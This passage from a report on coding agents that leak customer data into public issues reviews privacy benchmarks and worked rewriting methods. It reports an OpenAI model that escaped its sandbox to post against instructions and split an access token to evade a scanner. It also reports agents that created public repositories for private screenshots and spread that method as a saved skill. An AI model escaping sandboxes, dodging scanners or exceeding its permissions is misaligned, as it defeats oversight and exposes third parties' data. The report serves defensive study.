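| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 33.3% | 88.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 40.2% | 88.2% |

Using the privacy scores, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which leaked much more than their answers implied. The difference shrinks to two points for GPT-4 Turbo and reverses for both Llama models, which leaked less than their answers implied.

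The paper by Zharmagambetov and colleagues later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and that version may have a corrected table. A summary of the conference version on the website Paper Notes pairs the questioning scores with privacy scores and reports the reversal for the Llama models. But the summary seems to be machine-written, and it lists GPT-4 Turbo's questioning score as 84.6% instead of 76.8%, so it doesn't settle the matter.

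In the abstract of the conference version, Zharmagambetov and colleagues make a more cautious claim, that running an agent gives a more realistic measure than questioning it. This claim holds up because the error doesn't affect it. Questioning made two of the models look better than they were and two others look worse. A company that asks its agent whether it would ever put an account number in a public issue will probably get a reassuring answer but learn very little from it.

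### Newer models

The models tested in AGENTDAM are about two years old, and several generations have followed them. No AGENTDAM scores for models released in 2026 have been found, though some may exist. The time and expense may discourage testing, since running Claude through the full set took about 36 hours and cost about $1,200.

*GuardianAgentFlow* (2026), which proposes a privacy system for web agents, reuses 222 of the AGENTDAM tasks and sets the other 24 aside for development. It uses Llama 3.1 70B as its judge, while AGENTDAM used GPT-4o. A stricter or more lenient judge changes the leak rate even if the agents behave identically, so a difference between the two papers' scores is not evidence of progress or decline.

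PrivacyLens, published by Shao and colleagues in 2024, is the other well-known test that observes agents in action. According to Zharmagambetov and colleagues, it also starts from short sketches that a model expands, but its agents act in a text-only simulation and its situations are more socially complex. That complexity could make it better suited to support tickets in one respect, since deciding whether Reuter's remark about her manager belongs in an issue takes social judgement. The original PrivacyLens results also predate the models of 2026.

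More recent models do appear in the form-filling test by Cheong and colleagues, described in the previous section, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among those that disclosed private records to complete a form. So the weakness outlasted the models in AGENTDAM, at least in forms that encourage disclosure. Nobody can say from this whether a current agent writing a GitLab issue would leak more or less than GPT-4o did. (Later methods of prompting and training agents come up in the section on instructing them.)

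*Agents That Know Too Much* lists what a complete privacy evaluation of an agent would measure, including leaks through its search queries and tool calls, leaks from memory between sessions, and compliance with rules about purpose and recipient. Few existing tests cover more than two or three of these. AGENTDAM, for example, has no memory between sessions, so it couldn't detect an agent that learns a customer's name in one channel and repeats it in another during a later session.

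### Thousands of screenshots on public pages

In September 2026 the security vendor Glow reported that coding agents had leaked customers' data in images rather than text. Its *PixelLeak* describes more than 13,000 images of companies' internal software that were public on GitHub. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations and were in more than 900 repositories.

Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer's reasonable request for an agent to change how a screen looked. The colleagues reviewing the change needed before-and-after images. A person would add these to the pull request through GitHub's website, which stores them. Coding agents usually work from the command line, where, according to Glow, they had no equivalent way to upload images. So the agents put the images in a public repository, where anyone could see them.

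At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a repair to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal GitHub account and posted screenshots there that showed billing records for a utility company involved in the repair. At a financial firm, the exposed images included a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. Like Reuter's ticket, these screens were meant for a limited group and became public because a colleague needed to check a change.

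The manufacturer's security team hadn't noticed, and the images were still up when Glow got in touch. The agent ran on an employee's laptop, and the repository was outside the company's area on GitHub. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. The inventory of routes leaves out this destination. Even if a company makes all its repositories private, an agent with enough permission can still create a new public one.

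Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. Glow asked the agent to change the colour of the header in a version of the game Minesweeper, which was in a private repository, and to show the result. The agent created a second, public repository for two screenshots. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that the project was private and treated this as a technical obstacle, because GitHub wouldn't display images from a private repository to the reviewers. It also wanted to keep stray files out of the project, and a public repository solved both problems. In the passage that Glow quotes, the agent doesn't consider that someone may have made the project private for a reason.

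At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a set of reusable instructions, and were applying it to every development ticket. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features that were still weeks or months from release. A saved skill repeats the mistake with each new customer, whereas the saved notes described in the previous section can repeat a single customer's name.

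Glow sells protection, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers. Its account explains how the leaks happened in more detail than how Glow found and counted them, so outsiders can't easily check which images were internal or whether an agent posted each one. The page's description gives the number of repositories as more than 1,000, while the text gives it as more than 900. About a third of the organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations the agent found gitshot by itself, but elsewhere a developer may have chosen it and the agent just followed.

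The 13,000 images also can't be turned into a leak rate, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled properly in the same months. And the cause doesn't apply to text. These agents were working around a missing feature, whereas an agent that puts Reuter's complaint in a public issue is using GitHub as intended. The reasoning in the Minesweeper case is relevant to text, though, because the agent worked hard to get the material to the people who needed it without considering who else would receive it.

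### An agent that posted against instructions

The agents in Glow's cases had usually received no instruction about where the images could go. A clear instruction would presumably have helped, though one failed in a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to work by itself for very long periods. The model was taking part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a better method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions said to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, and the model did so.

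To submit a pull request, the model had to break out of a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. This took about an hour. Earlier models had also tried to submit one but gave up when they were blocked.

No customer was involved, and the leaked information was OpenAI's own research. But the same conflict between two sets of instructions could easily arise with a ticket. Suppose a company tells its agent to keep customers' details private, and the public project's maintainers use their issue form to request the complete error log and a description of who is affected. An agent trying to get its issue accepted has a reason to follow the form. Most agents already have permission to post, so they wouldn't need to escape from anything.

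OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. Claude read the pull request, used the method and gave credit for it. So other people's agents can also pick up leaked text and republish it before anyone takes it down.

OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over a long session, and trained the new model to do better. An agent that works through a support queue all night might leave out customers' names at first but include them later, though OpenAI didn't test that. In a different task, a scanner stopped the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces where the scanner wouldn't detect the whole token.

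OpenAI paused the model's internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be minor. It has reported no serious evasion in the several weeks after restoring access. OpenAI was assessing its own fix on few cases, but its account of the original incident is more convincing than most because it had nothing to gain by inventing it.

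### The number nobody has published

None of these studies measures how often a coding agent restates a customer's ticket in a public issue and includes the customer's details. The first-hand accounts describe similar problems, but not this one. The leak that marcusquinn documented exposed the names of projects, not customers, and nibzard's agent had no customer data to include. Users may have reported closer cases in the agent makers' issue trackers, but those reports wouldn't show how often this happens either.

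An outsider would find it difficult to count these leaks. Screenshots of an internal billing system are easy to recognise, but a sentence in a public issue saying that Hollins Freight's export drops a row could come from a leaked ticket or from a Hollins Freight employee who reported the fault on GitHub herself. Only someone who has read the ticket can tell which. The companies with the most embarrassing leaks also have the strongest reason to delete them before researchers find them.

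The software maker doesn't have this difficulty, because it has both the tickets and the issues. It could compare the last hundred public posts that its agent wrote from private reports with their sources, and count how many contain customers' details. It would learn more about its own agent this way than from AGENTDAM, because the tickets, the instructions and the model would all be its own.

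## Rewriting a private report as a public issue

A ticket often still identifies the customer after the names are deleted, even if it looks safe to publish. A better method is to use the ticket only to reproduce the fault in a test, and then to write the public issue from scratch about what happened in that test.

### One ticket, two issues

In another invented example, Aroha Pickering is the IT lead at Southlight Dental, a group of clinics in New Zealand. The clinics take bookings with software that hairdressers and driving schools use too. Its maker has 4,000 business customers and develops the code in public on GitHub. Pickering writes to the support desk:

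> I'm the IT lead at Southlight Dental, account 58213. Since Monday's update to 8.4 our patient export dies halfway. It gets to Niamh O'Hanlon, who had a root canal on the 14th, and stops with "unexpected text after closing quote". We're on the Group plan and our insurer wants the list by the 30th. I've lost two evenings to this and I'm starting to think your testers are asleep. Aroha Pickering

A careless agent opens this issue:

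> **URGENT: patient export broken for Southlight Dental (NZ), account 58213**
>
> Aroha Pickering, IT lead, reports that the export stops at patient Niamh O'Hanlon (root canal, 14th) with "unexpected text after closing quote". They are on the Group plan and their insurer needs the list by the 30th. The customer is very unhappy: "I've lost two evenings to this and I'm starting to think your testers are asleep."

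The agent has published details of the dental treatment of a patient, O'Hanlon, who never wrote to the software maker and probably doesn't know the company exists. The issue is also a poor bug report, because the agent copied the surname without considering what was unusual about it, and a programmer still has to discover that the apostrophe matters.

A careful agent would try the export with a test contact, find the cause, and write this:

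> **Contact export stops when a surname contains an apostrophe**
>
> Version: 8.4 (8.3 works)
>
> To reproduce: add a contact with the surname O'Example, then export all contacts.
>
> Expected: a file with one row for each contact.
>
> Actual: the export stops with "unexpected text after closing quote" and saves no file. The only known workaround is to change the surname.
>
> Internal reference: SUP-2291

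After repairing the fault, the agent opens a pull request with this description:

> **Escape apostrophes in the contact export**
>
> The export puts each value between single quotation marks. An apostrophe inside a value, as in O'Example, ends the value early and stops the export. This change doubles such apostrophes so that the program treats them as text. It adds tests with an apostrophe at the beginning, in the middle and at the end of a surname.
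>
> Fixes #812

The commit message is shorter:

> export: escape apostrophes in contact values
>
> An apostrophe in a value such as O'Example closed the surrounding quotation marks early and stopped the export. Double it so that the program treats it as text.
>
> Fixes #812

The agent replaced "patient" with "contact", the word used in the software's menus. Pickering says "patient" because she works in dentistry, so the word would have revealed that the customer was in health care. The pull request and commit message cite public issue 812, so the private reference is unnecessary there.

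A good commit message rarely needs to mention the reporter. According to *Submitting patches* in the Linux kernel documentation, the explanation should make sense to a competent reader who has long forgotten the original discussion, and it should include the symptoms because people search old commit messages for them. The message above does both without mentioning that a customer was involved.

### Deciding what to keep

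The agent starts by listing every detail in the ticket, including those that seem technical. For each one, it checks whether a programmer could reproduce the fault and the team could decide how urgent the repair is without that detail. If both are possible, the agent leaves the detail out. Otherwise it looks for a vaguer or invented version that would serve the same purpose.

| Detail in the ticket | Does anyone need it to reproduce the fault? | Does anyone need it to rank the fault? | In the public issue |
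|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering's name and job | No | No | Drop |
| Southlight Dental, account 58213 | No | Perhaps, but only the maker's staff | Drop, keep in the private ticket |
| New Zealand | No, the export fails under other regional settings too | No | Drop |
| Group plan | No, it fails on every plan | Perhaps, but only the maker's staff | Drop, keep in the private ticket |
| Monday's update to 8.4 | The version, but not the day | No | Keep "8.4" |
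| "Patient export" | Yes, to know which export fails | No | Replace with "contact export" |
| The name Niamh O'Hanlon | The apostrophe in the surname | No | Replace with "O'Example" |
| Root canal on the 14th | No | No | Drop |
| The error message | Yes | No | Keep |
| Two lost evenings, sleeping testers | No | Yes, as a sign that the customer is stuck | Generalise to "saves no file" and the lack of a good workaround |
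| The insurer's deadline | No | Perhaps, but only the maker's staff | Drop, keep in the private ticket |

An agent that can run the software can check the second column by changing one detail at a time and seeing whether the export still fails. The country, for example, could have mattered, because regional settings affect how software writes dates and numbers. If the export had failed only under New Zealand settings, the issue would need to say "with the regional setting English (New Zealand)", which anyone can choose, rather than "a customer in New Zealand", which describes a person or firm.

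If the agent can't run the software, it should leave doubtful details out of the issue and mark them as untested in the private ticket. A detail may be impossible to take back once strangers have read it. If a programmer needs one that was left out, they can ask for it, and adding it takes a minute.

Ranking an issue usually doesn't require publishing private details, because the people who set priorities tend to work for the company and can read the ticket. GitLab develops its product largely in the open. Its *Customer Issues Prioritization Framework* describes how employees comment on an issue with a link to the customer's record in Salesforce, which holds sales data, or to the ticket in Zendesk, which holds support data. A model, updated daily, uses these links to help calculate the issue's priority. The size of a customer's contract can therefore affect the ranking without appearing in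 the issue.

The agent also needs to check that the fault belongs in a public issue. An apostrophe in a surname that only breaks an export file is safe to report publicly. But if the software pasted surnames into a database command, the same apostrophe might let an attacker run their own commands, and the steps to reproduce the fault would be instructions for the attack. Under GitLab's *Confidentiality levels*, such vulnerabilities stay internal until GitLab has repaired them.

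Finally, someone who hasn't read the ticket should read everything the agent is about to publish and try to guess who reported the fault. A second model session given only the draft can also do this. The agent that wrote the draft is a poor judge because it already knows who reported the fault and may not notice how much a phrase gives away. The check must include the branch name and the test data, since an agent can keep identifying details out of the issue and then add a test called "ohanlon_southlight" to the code.

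### When the private value causes the fault

O'Hanlon's surname is private, but it also makes the export fail. The issue has to include the feature of the name that causes the failure without including the name itself. The agent can find that feature by changing the name and running the export again. "OHanlon" exports correctly, so the apostrophe is probably the cause. "O'Example" fails, so the other letters don't matter. A name with an apostrophe at the end also fails, so the position doesn't matter either.

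The agent has to preserve the exact character. The straight apostrophe is U+0027 in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Word processors often change it to the curly U+2019, and some Tongan and Samoan names contain a similar-looking mark for a glottal stop. An agent that retypes the name could replace one character with another and then report that the fault doesn't exist. If only one of them triggers the fault, the issue should give its Unicode number.

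The same approach works for other private values. If a birth date of 29 February breaks the export, an invented contact born on that day will break it too. If the export fails because a medical note is too long, the agent can replace the note with the same number of x's. It should choose values that clearly belong to nobody, because a made-up phone number may reach a real person, and the name "O'Neill" could belong to another patient at the same clinic. For email addresses, it can use the domain example.com, which is reserved for documentation.

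Sometimes the form of the failing input is enough to identify the customer. Suppose an export fails only for a business whose name begins with a digit and contains an umlaut. The software maker may have just one such customer. The agent should first test whether either feature causes the failure on its own. If the failure requires both, the public issue can refer to "some business names" while the failing example stays in the private tracker. This isn't perfect, because readers may later be able to tell from the fixed code which kind of name caused the failure.

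*Better Bug Reporting With Better Privacy* (Castro, Costa and Martin, 2008) describes a tool that automates the search for a harmless replacement for the input that makes a program fail. The tool follows the program as it processes the original input. At each point where the program could have taken another path, the tool records the condition the input met, such as "this character is an apostrophe". A solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of conditions, then produces a new input that leads to the same failure but is otherwise unrelated to the original. The tool also estimates how much private information the new input still reveals.

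Clause and Orso (2011) built on this technique in *Camouflage*. In the cases they tried, the new inputs still caused the failures but shared no sensitive information with the originals. Both tools work on data that a program processes, so they could replace O'Hanlon's surname but couldn't rewrite Pickering's complaint about the testers.

### How few details identify a customer

Suppose the agent had removed all the names but written that the report came from "a dental group in New Zealand on the Group plan". Of the maker's 4,000 customers, 2% are in New Zealand, 5% are in dentistry and 25% are on the Group plan. If these traits are independent, so that being in New Zealand makes a customer neither more nor less likely to be a dental group or to have that plan, the number of customers with all three is

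4,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.

This is an average, so Southlight may not be the only match. Southlight fits the description, and each of the other 79 customers in New Zealand has a 1.25% chance of fitting it too (5% of 25%), so on average there is about one more match. The chance that there are no others is about 37%. The description gives Southlight little anonymity, because someone who picked at random from a list of the matching customers would be right about 63% of the time.

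Leaving out only the plan would raise the expected number of matches from 1 to 4. Leaving out only the trade would raise it to 20, and leaving out only the country would raise it to 50. The rarest trait rules out the most candidates, so an agent gains little by removing the plan and keeping the country.

Customers' traits are seldom independent. If a dental supplier in New Zealand resells the software, perhaps 30% of the customers there are in dentistry, and six of them would be on the Group plan. If almost all the customers in New Zealand are small shops on cheaper plans, Southlight could easily be the only match. The maker can count the matches in its own database, but a count is useful only for a detail that a programmer needs. This ticket doesn't require one, because the country, trade and plan all failed the necessity test.

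An outsider without such a database may still be able to identify a customer, because companies show customers' logos on their websites, job adverts mention the software that applicants will use, and people in a small trade know each other. GitLab requires an issue to be confidential if it needs specific information about a customer, including the company's name, its employees' names and the number of users. The same restriction applies to any description that could identify the customer.

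In the best-known result of this kind, Latanya Sweeney found that postcode, birth date and gender uniquely identify 87% of the US population. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites her finding and tests how well language models can identify people from less structured information. The researchers took 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web access a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and nine in ten of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

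These people had made no effort to hide, and the summaries drew on their past comments and stories, so the 67% doesn't apply to an eight-line issue. The cost matters more here, because a determined investigator could always have connected "a dental group in New Zealand" with Southlight, but few people would have spent an afternoon doing it.

Details also accumulate across posts. In another test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match the same person's comments in different film forums on Reddit. At a threshold where 90% of the matches were correct, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Three issues that each reveal one trait of Southlight could therefore together identify it, if a reader can tell that they concern the same customer.

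### Why not to quote the complaint

Pickering's remark about the testers doesn't help anyone fix the export, but an agent may quote it to show how badly the fault affects her. The useful part is the symptom, that the export saves no file, and the issue above includes it. A quotation would add her tone and her exact words, which readers can search for.

The risk that a quotation will lead back to its writer is well documented for text that is already online. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 health research articles based on Twitter posts, 81 of which quoted at least one tweet. By searching for the quoted words, Ayers and colleagues found at least one of the people quoted in 68 of those 81 articles (84%).

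Search engines have no copy of Pickering's email, so this figure doesn't apply to private tickets. But angry customers often complain in more than one place. If she also used the sentence quoted in the issue in a review of the software, searching for it would lead to her. Colleagues she had sent the email to would recognise the quotation without searching.

*Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* points out that members of a small community can sometimes recognise themselves and their neighbours in research about them, and that the timing of online messages can help link accounts. GitHub shows when an issue was opened. If an agent posts three minutes after Pickering writes, her colleagues can guess that the issue came from her report, even if it is well written. Posting the day's issues together would make this harder, but few companies will want to delay an urgent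 repair to do this.

Language models add another risk because they can sometimes recognise a writer by style. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It also gave the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

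Someone like Pickering is probably safe from this. The models rely on having seen a person's writing in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 was right less than 2% of the time for writers it said it didn't know at all. One angry sentence also presumably gives a model less to go on than a whole review. But people who write to the makers of programming tools are often programmers with years of public posts, and an agent can't tell from a ticket whether a customer is one of them.

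### How well a model can anonymise a text

An agent could keep the complaint and change its style. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model write a short profile of a writer's habits and then rewrite the text to suppress them. On blog posts and reviews, this preserved the meaning and reduced the accuracy of author-recognition software by 60–70% (measured by F1, a score that combines missed and mistaken identifications). But Desai and colleagues report that rewriting with AI helps only partly. Preserving the meaning also reveals too much here, because a paraphrase of the remark about the testers still shows that a customer insulted them.

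Facts are harder to disguise than style. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an AI agent had already identified through web searches. They anonymised the transcripts in several ways and had three other models with web search try to identify the speakers again. Each range in the table runs from the least to the most successful of these three models.

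| Method | Speakers identified, of 53 | Useful content that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects and replaces names and other identifiers | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model with detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| An earlier method that rewrites repeatedly | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, Li and colleagues' own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |

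AURA first has a model search the web to find which details in a particular transcript could identify the speaker. It adds these to a standard list of eight kinds of detail, including age, occupation and location. A model then removes the risky passages, writes several vaguer versions of each, and chooses mainly the ones that reveal least. With only the standard list, AURA failed to protect between 3 and 14 speakers. The agent rewriting Pickering's ticket should likewise list the identifying details in that ticket, since no standard list would include an insurer's deadline.

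The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, perhaps because they also specified what to preserve. If so, an agent told to keep all the technical context could make the same mistake.

Li and colleagues chose these transcripts because their speakers were identifiable, so an average ticket would be safer than the table suggests. Their task was also harder than writing an issue, because their "useful content" included facts about the speaker's background. Interview researchers want to know who thinks what. A programmer doesn't need Pickering's background, so an agent can remove all of it without making the issue worse. This is the main argument for writing the issue from the test instead of the ticket. The agent then never has to decide how vague to make "a dental group in New Zealand".

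### References that only colleagues can open

The maker's staff can use the line "Internal reference: SUP-2291" to find Pickering's ticket, but it reveals almost nothing to anyone else. Opaque references like this are common in open projects. Programmers at Odoo, a maker of business software, end commit messages with the relevant references, and Odoo's *Git guidelines* give "opw-123" as the format for a ticket. GitLab permits links as well as numbers. Its *Customer Service Skills*, a public checklist for new support staff, warns them not to add customer names or logs but allows a link to the Zendesk ticket.

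The Linux kernel's developers are stricter. They mark a fixed bug with a "Closes:" line that links to the report, and in that line "private bug trackers and invalid URLs are forbidden", according to their documentation. They give no reason, but the project's contributors work for many different companies, and most of them couldn't open a private link. A private reference should therefore only be added to a description that is complete without it. For example, an outside volunteer couldn't use "See SUP-2291 for steps to reproduce".

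A reference can also reveal more than its author intended. Some trackers put a ticket's title in its web address, so a link might end in "southlight-dental-export-broken". Some companies give each large customer its own ticket prefix, so the "SLD" in "SLD-14" would connect every public issue about Southlight. The ticket number shouldn't identify the customer. Pickering has probably seen SUP-2291 in the subject line of the support desk's replies, so she and anyone who received a copy can recognise it on GitHub. Once a ticket number has appeared in public, support staff shouldn't accept it as proof of a caller's identity.

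A company can avoid these problems by leaving the reference out of the public issue and adding a note such as "public issue 812" to the private ticket. A programmer who wants the background can then search the private tracker for 812. This takes slightly longer, and the company loses the connection if the old notes disappear when it changes trackers.

### Naming customers and crediting reporters

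GitLab faced the same problem with human writers when it announced that it was moving its internal issues, feature requests and bugs, including those from customers, to public repositories (GitLab, 2015). It promised not to name the customers and to link to internal tools instead. Staff would clean the logs or leave them out and describe the symptoms of the fault.

GitLab's *Handling data as a Support Engineer* currently says that screenshots with a customer's name and quotations that identify the customer don't belong in a public issue. Support staff can make the whole issue confidential or put the material in a confidential comment. GitLab also warns that a system approved for sensitive data may still expose it, because the same website hosts both public and private projects. An agent with permission to use GitLab or GitHub needs the same warning.

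Some reporters want their names to appear. Kernel developers credit people who find bugs with a "Reported-by:" line that gives a name and email address, partly to encourage them to help again. The long-standing rule in the kernel documentation was to ask permission before crediting someone who had reported a bug privately. In *PSA*, Ryabitsev (2019) urged developers to ask even those who had reported a bug in public. He wrote that reporters should understand that their details would remain permanently in the project's history and in archives run by several organisations.

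Under the newer rule, a compromise that Leemhuis set out in *docs*, most such credits need the person's explicit permission. A patch can include a "Reported-by:" line without permission if the person reported the bug in public and has already contributed to the kernel under the same name and address. Leemhuis also warned about the kernel's own bug tracker, where anyone can read the reports but only logged-in users can see the email addresses. A maintainer had told the kernel's developers that his employer received a complaint under the EU's data-protection law after someone copied one of those addresses into a public patch description.

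Under any of these rules, the agent should not credit Pickering unless she agrees, because she wrote to a private support desk. If the maker likes to thank people, a support worker can ask her and explain that her name would be hard to remove later. Her consent would cover her own name, but not her patient's and not necessarily Southlight's.

### Whether stripped reports are harder to fix

Programmers may object that nobody knows in advance which detail will matter. Pickering mentioned in passing that the trouble began on Monday, and a fault that seemed to depend on an apostrophe could turn out to depend on a job that runs every Monday night. If an agent removes the day, people reading the public issue lose that clue. This affects outside volunteers most, since they can't look up the ticket.

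No known study compares repair times for full and stripped reports, so it is unclear how much removing details slows repairs. The available evidence is indirect but fairly reassuring. Castro and colleagues and Clause and Orso showed that programmers can often reproduce a failure using data other than the customer's. The kernel's developers ask contributors not to paste whole logs into commit messages because timestamps and lists of loaded modules distract from the few lines that explain the fault, a reason unrelated to privacy. In Brave's tests of shopping agents, described in the previous section, removing irrelevant details beforehand helped the agents complete their tasks.

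An agent can judge which details are unnecessary only if it has first reproduced the fault. If the export fails every time with O'Example and never with Example, on any day of the week, Monday is irrelevant and the short issue is better than the ticket. If the agent couldn't reproduce the fault, it should say in the issue that the cause is unconfirmed and leave the full ticket with the maker's programmers, who can ask Pickering what else happened on Monday.

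## Instructing the agent and testing whether it complies

A company can use a standing instruction, which the agent receives without anyone retyping it, to tell the agent how to rewrite tickets. The instruction won't help in sessions that never load it, and agents ignore some of the instructions they do load. The company therefore has to put the instruction where sessions will load it and then test the agent on invented tickets.

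### Where standing instructions live

The system prompt is the text that comes before the user's request at the start of a session. An instruction there applies to everything the agent does, in any repository. If the product lets the company edit the system prompt, a ban on publishing customers' details belongs there, because a ticket can turn up in any session.

Programmers also write instructions in a file in the repository, commonly named AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md or copilot-instructions.md. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents load these files automatically at the start of a session. Each file covers only work in its own repository. If an engineer in Slack asks for an issue and the agent opens it without loading the project's files, the agent may never receive the instruction. In Glow's Minesweeper test, the agent started in a private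 repository and published from a new public one, which presumably had no instruction file. The private repositories therefore need the rule too.

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories have an AGENTS.md file, a CLAUDE.md file or both. In most repositories with both, one file points to the other, but 598 keep separate text in each. A company with separate files has to add the rule to both, or an agent that loads only one may miss it. Anyone can read the instruction file in a public repository, so it shouldn't use real customers as examples.

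A saved skill covers only the sessions in which the agent uses it. That suits a long procedure for filing bugs, but a basic ban shouldn't depend on the agent choosing the right skill. Glow's screenshot case also showed how quickly a bad skill can spread. The ban could instead go in the description of the "create issue" tool, which tells the agent what the tool does and how to use it. It would then cover every session that has the tool, but not issues the agent posts from the command line.

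### A model instruction

The maker of the booking software could give its agent this instruction:

> Before you post, check whether the repository is public. If you can't tell, assume that it is. Anyone on the internet can read a public repository's issues, comments, pull requests, commit messages, branch names, test data and images, and copies may survive deletion. Don't publish anything from a ticket, private tracker or chat that could show who reported a fault or whom it affected. This includes names, contact details, account numbers, the customer's trade, location, plan and deadlines, and anyone's own words, even paraphrased. Instead, reproduce the fault with invented data and give the version, steps, expected result and actual result of that test. You may add the ticket number. If you aren't sure about a detail, leave it out and mention it in the private ticket. If the issue makes no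 sense without it, ask in the private ticket and wait for an answer before you post. Follow these rules even if a form requires more detail or another user asks for it.

The instruction begins with who can read the issue, because an agent may otherwise consider only the colleagues who need it, as the agent in the Minesweeper test did.

The ban states its purpose before its examples because an agent given only a list might publish private information the list leaves out, such as a customer's planned merger.

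Telling the agent what it may write in place of the private details lets it complete the issue. The issue form still requires a description, and an agent that knows only what it mustn't write may write one too vague to use, or may copy from the ticket anyway.

The last paragraph allows the agent to stop. This will delay some issues, but a delay does less harm than a leak. The sentence about forms covers conflicts like the one that led OpenAI's model to post on GitHub.

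Anthropic seems to have written a similar ban for its own work. In March 2026 it accidentally published Claude Code's source code, as it confirmed in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* quotes an instruction from that code that commit messages in contributions to public projects "MUST NOT contain ANY Anthropic-internal information". Axios doesn't mention the instruction, so its wording is less well supported than the leak itself. The quoted lines don't specify what to write instead, though the full instruction may.

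### How often agents follow instruction files

Voria and colleagues collected 621 versions of instruction files from 268 repositories, along with 6,541 commits that agents made while those files were in force. They had a language model turn the instructions into small programs that check whether a commit complies. They could test 2,053 instructions this way, and the average compliance rate per instruction was 59.8%.

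Few instructions were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Some of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions applied to only one commit, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme or the other.

The checking programs were unreliable too. One of the researchers inspected 94 of them and found that only 71.3% worked as intended. A common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction as a requirement, which makes agents look less obedient than they are. Other programs reported compliance unless they found a violation, which makes agents look more obedient. The percentages are therefore rough, and none of them measures whether agents keep customers' details out of issues. But they suggest that a company should test each important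 rule separately, because an agent that obeys most of the file may ignore one line every time.

Voria and colleagues also point out that some clear instructions leave no evidence of whether the agent followed them. For example, a commit doesn't show whether the agent ran a particular check first. "Consider privacy before posting" has the same weakness. "List in the private ticket what you left out and why" is better because it produces a list that someone can check.

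### Making the agent judge each detail

Writing the decisions down may also improve them. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 493 cases from PrivacyLens, the text-only simulation mentioned earlier. With an initial prompt that asked for discretion in general terms, the model leaked some private information in 33.1% of cases, even though it recognised such information as private 98% of the time when asked directly. Its written reasoning dealt almost entirely with finishing the task and seldom mentioned privacy.

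Wang and colleagues then added a check before the agent writes its message. The agent lists every flow of information that the message would create, using Nissenbaum's five parameters, then decides whether each flow is appropriate and gives a short reason. For Pickering's ticket, one entry would be O'Hanlon's dental treatment passing from the clinic to the public without her consent. The agent would judge this flow inappropriate and leave the treatment out of the issue.

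This check cut GPT-4o's leak rate to 8.3%. When Wang and colleagues let the models judge the flows without writing the judgements out, GPT-4o's rate rose to 11.4%, and that of Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, rose from 15.9% to 30.6%. The check can fail even when the agent writes everything down. In 11 of the 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1, the agent had correctly decided to withhold the information but then included it anyway.

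The agent leaked more often when it had to use working email and note-taking tools instead of reading a prepared record. OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of the prepared cases and 26.3% of the live ones, where failed and repeated searches cluttered its context. The check reduced the live rate to 8.0% when placed in the system prompt, 8.7% in the email tool's description, and 5.3% as a separate tool that the agent had to call before sending. The best and worst of these differ by about five of 150 cases, and the separate tool performed worst when two agents wrote to each other. A company can therefore choose the placement that covers the most sessions.

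Another approach is to advise the agent right after it reads something private. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second, often much smaller model reads what the agent has just retrieved and writes guidance for its next step. For Pickering's ticket, the guidance might be "use an invented surname with an apostrophe". The method was tested in a simulation where one agent holds another person's data and another agent asks for it. With no protection, the agent withheld 35.5% of the private items. A fixed privacy prompt raised this to 48.1%, and the guidance raised it to 75.9%. The prompt also made the agent less helpful, while the guidance made it slightly more helpful. The comparison covers only 15 scenarios, each run five times, and it differs from public issues, where readers don't usually press the agent for a customer's name.

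### Training models to judge disclosures

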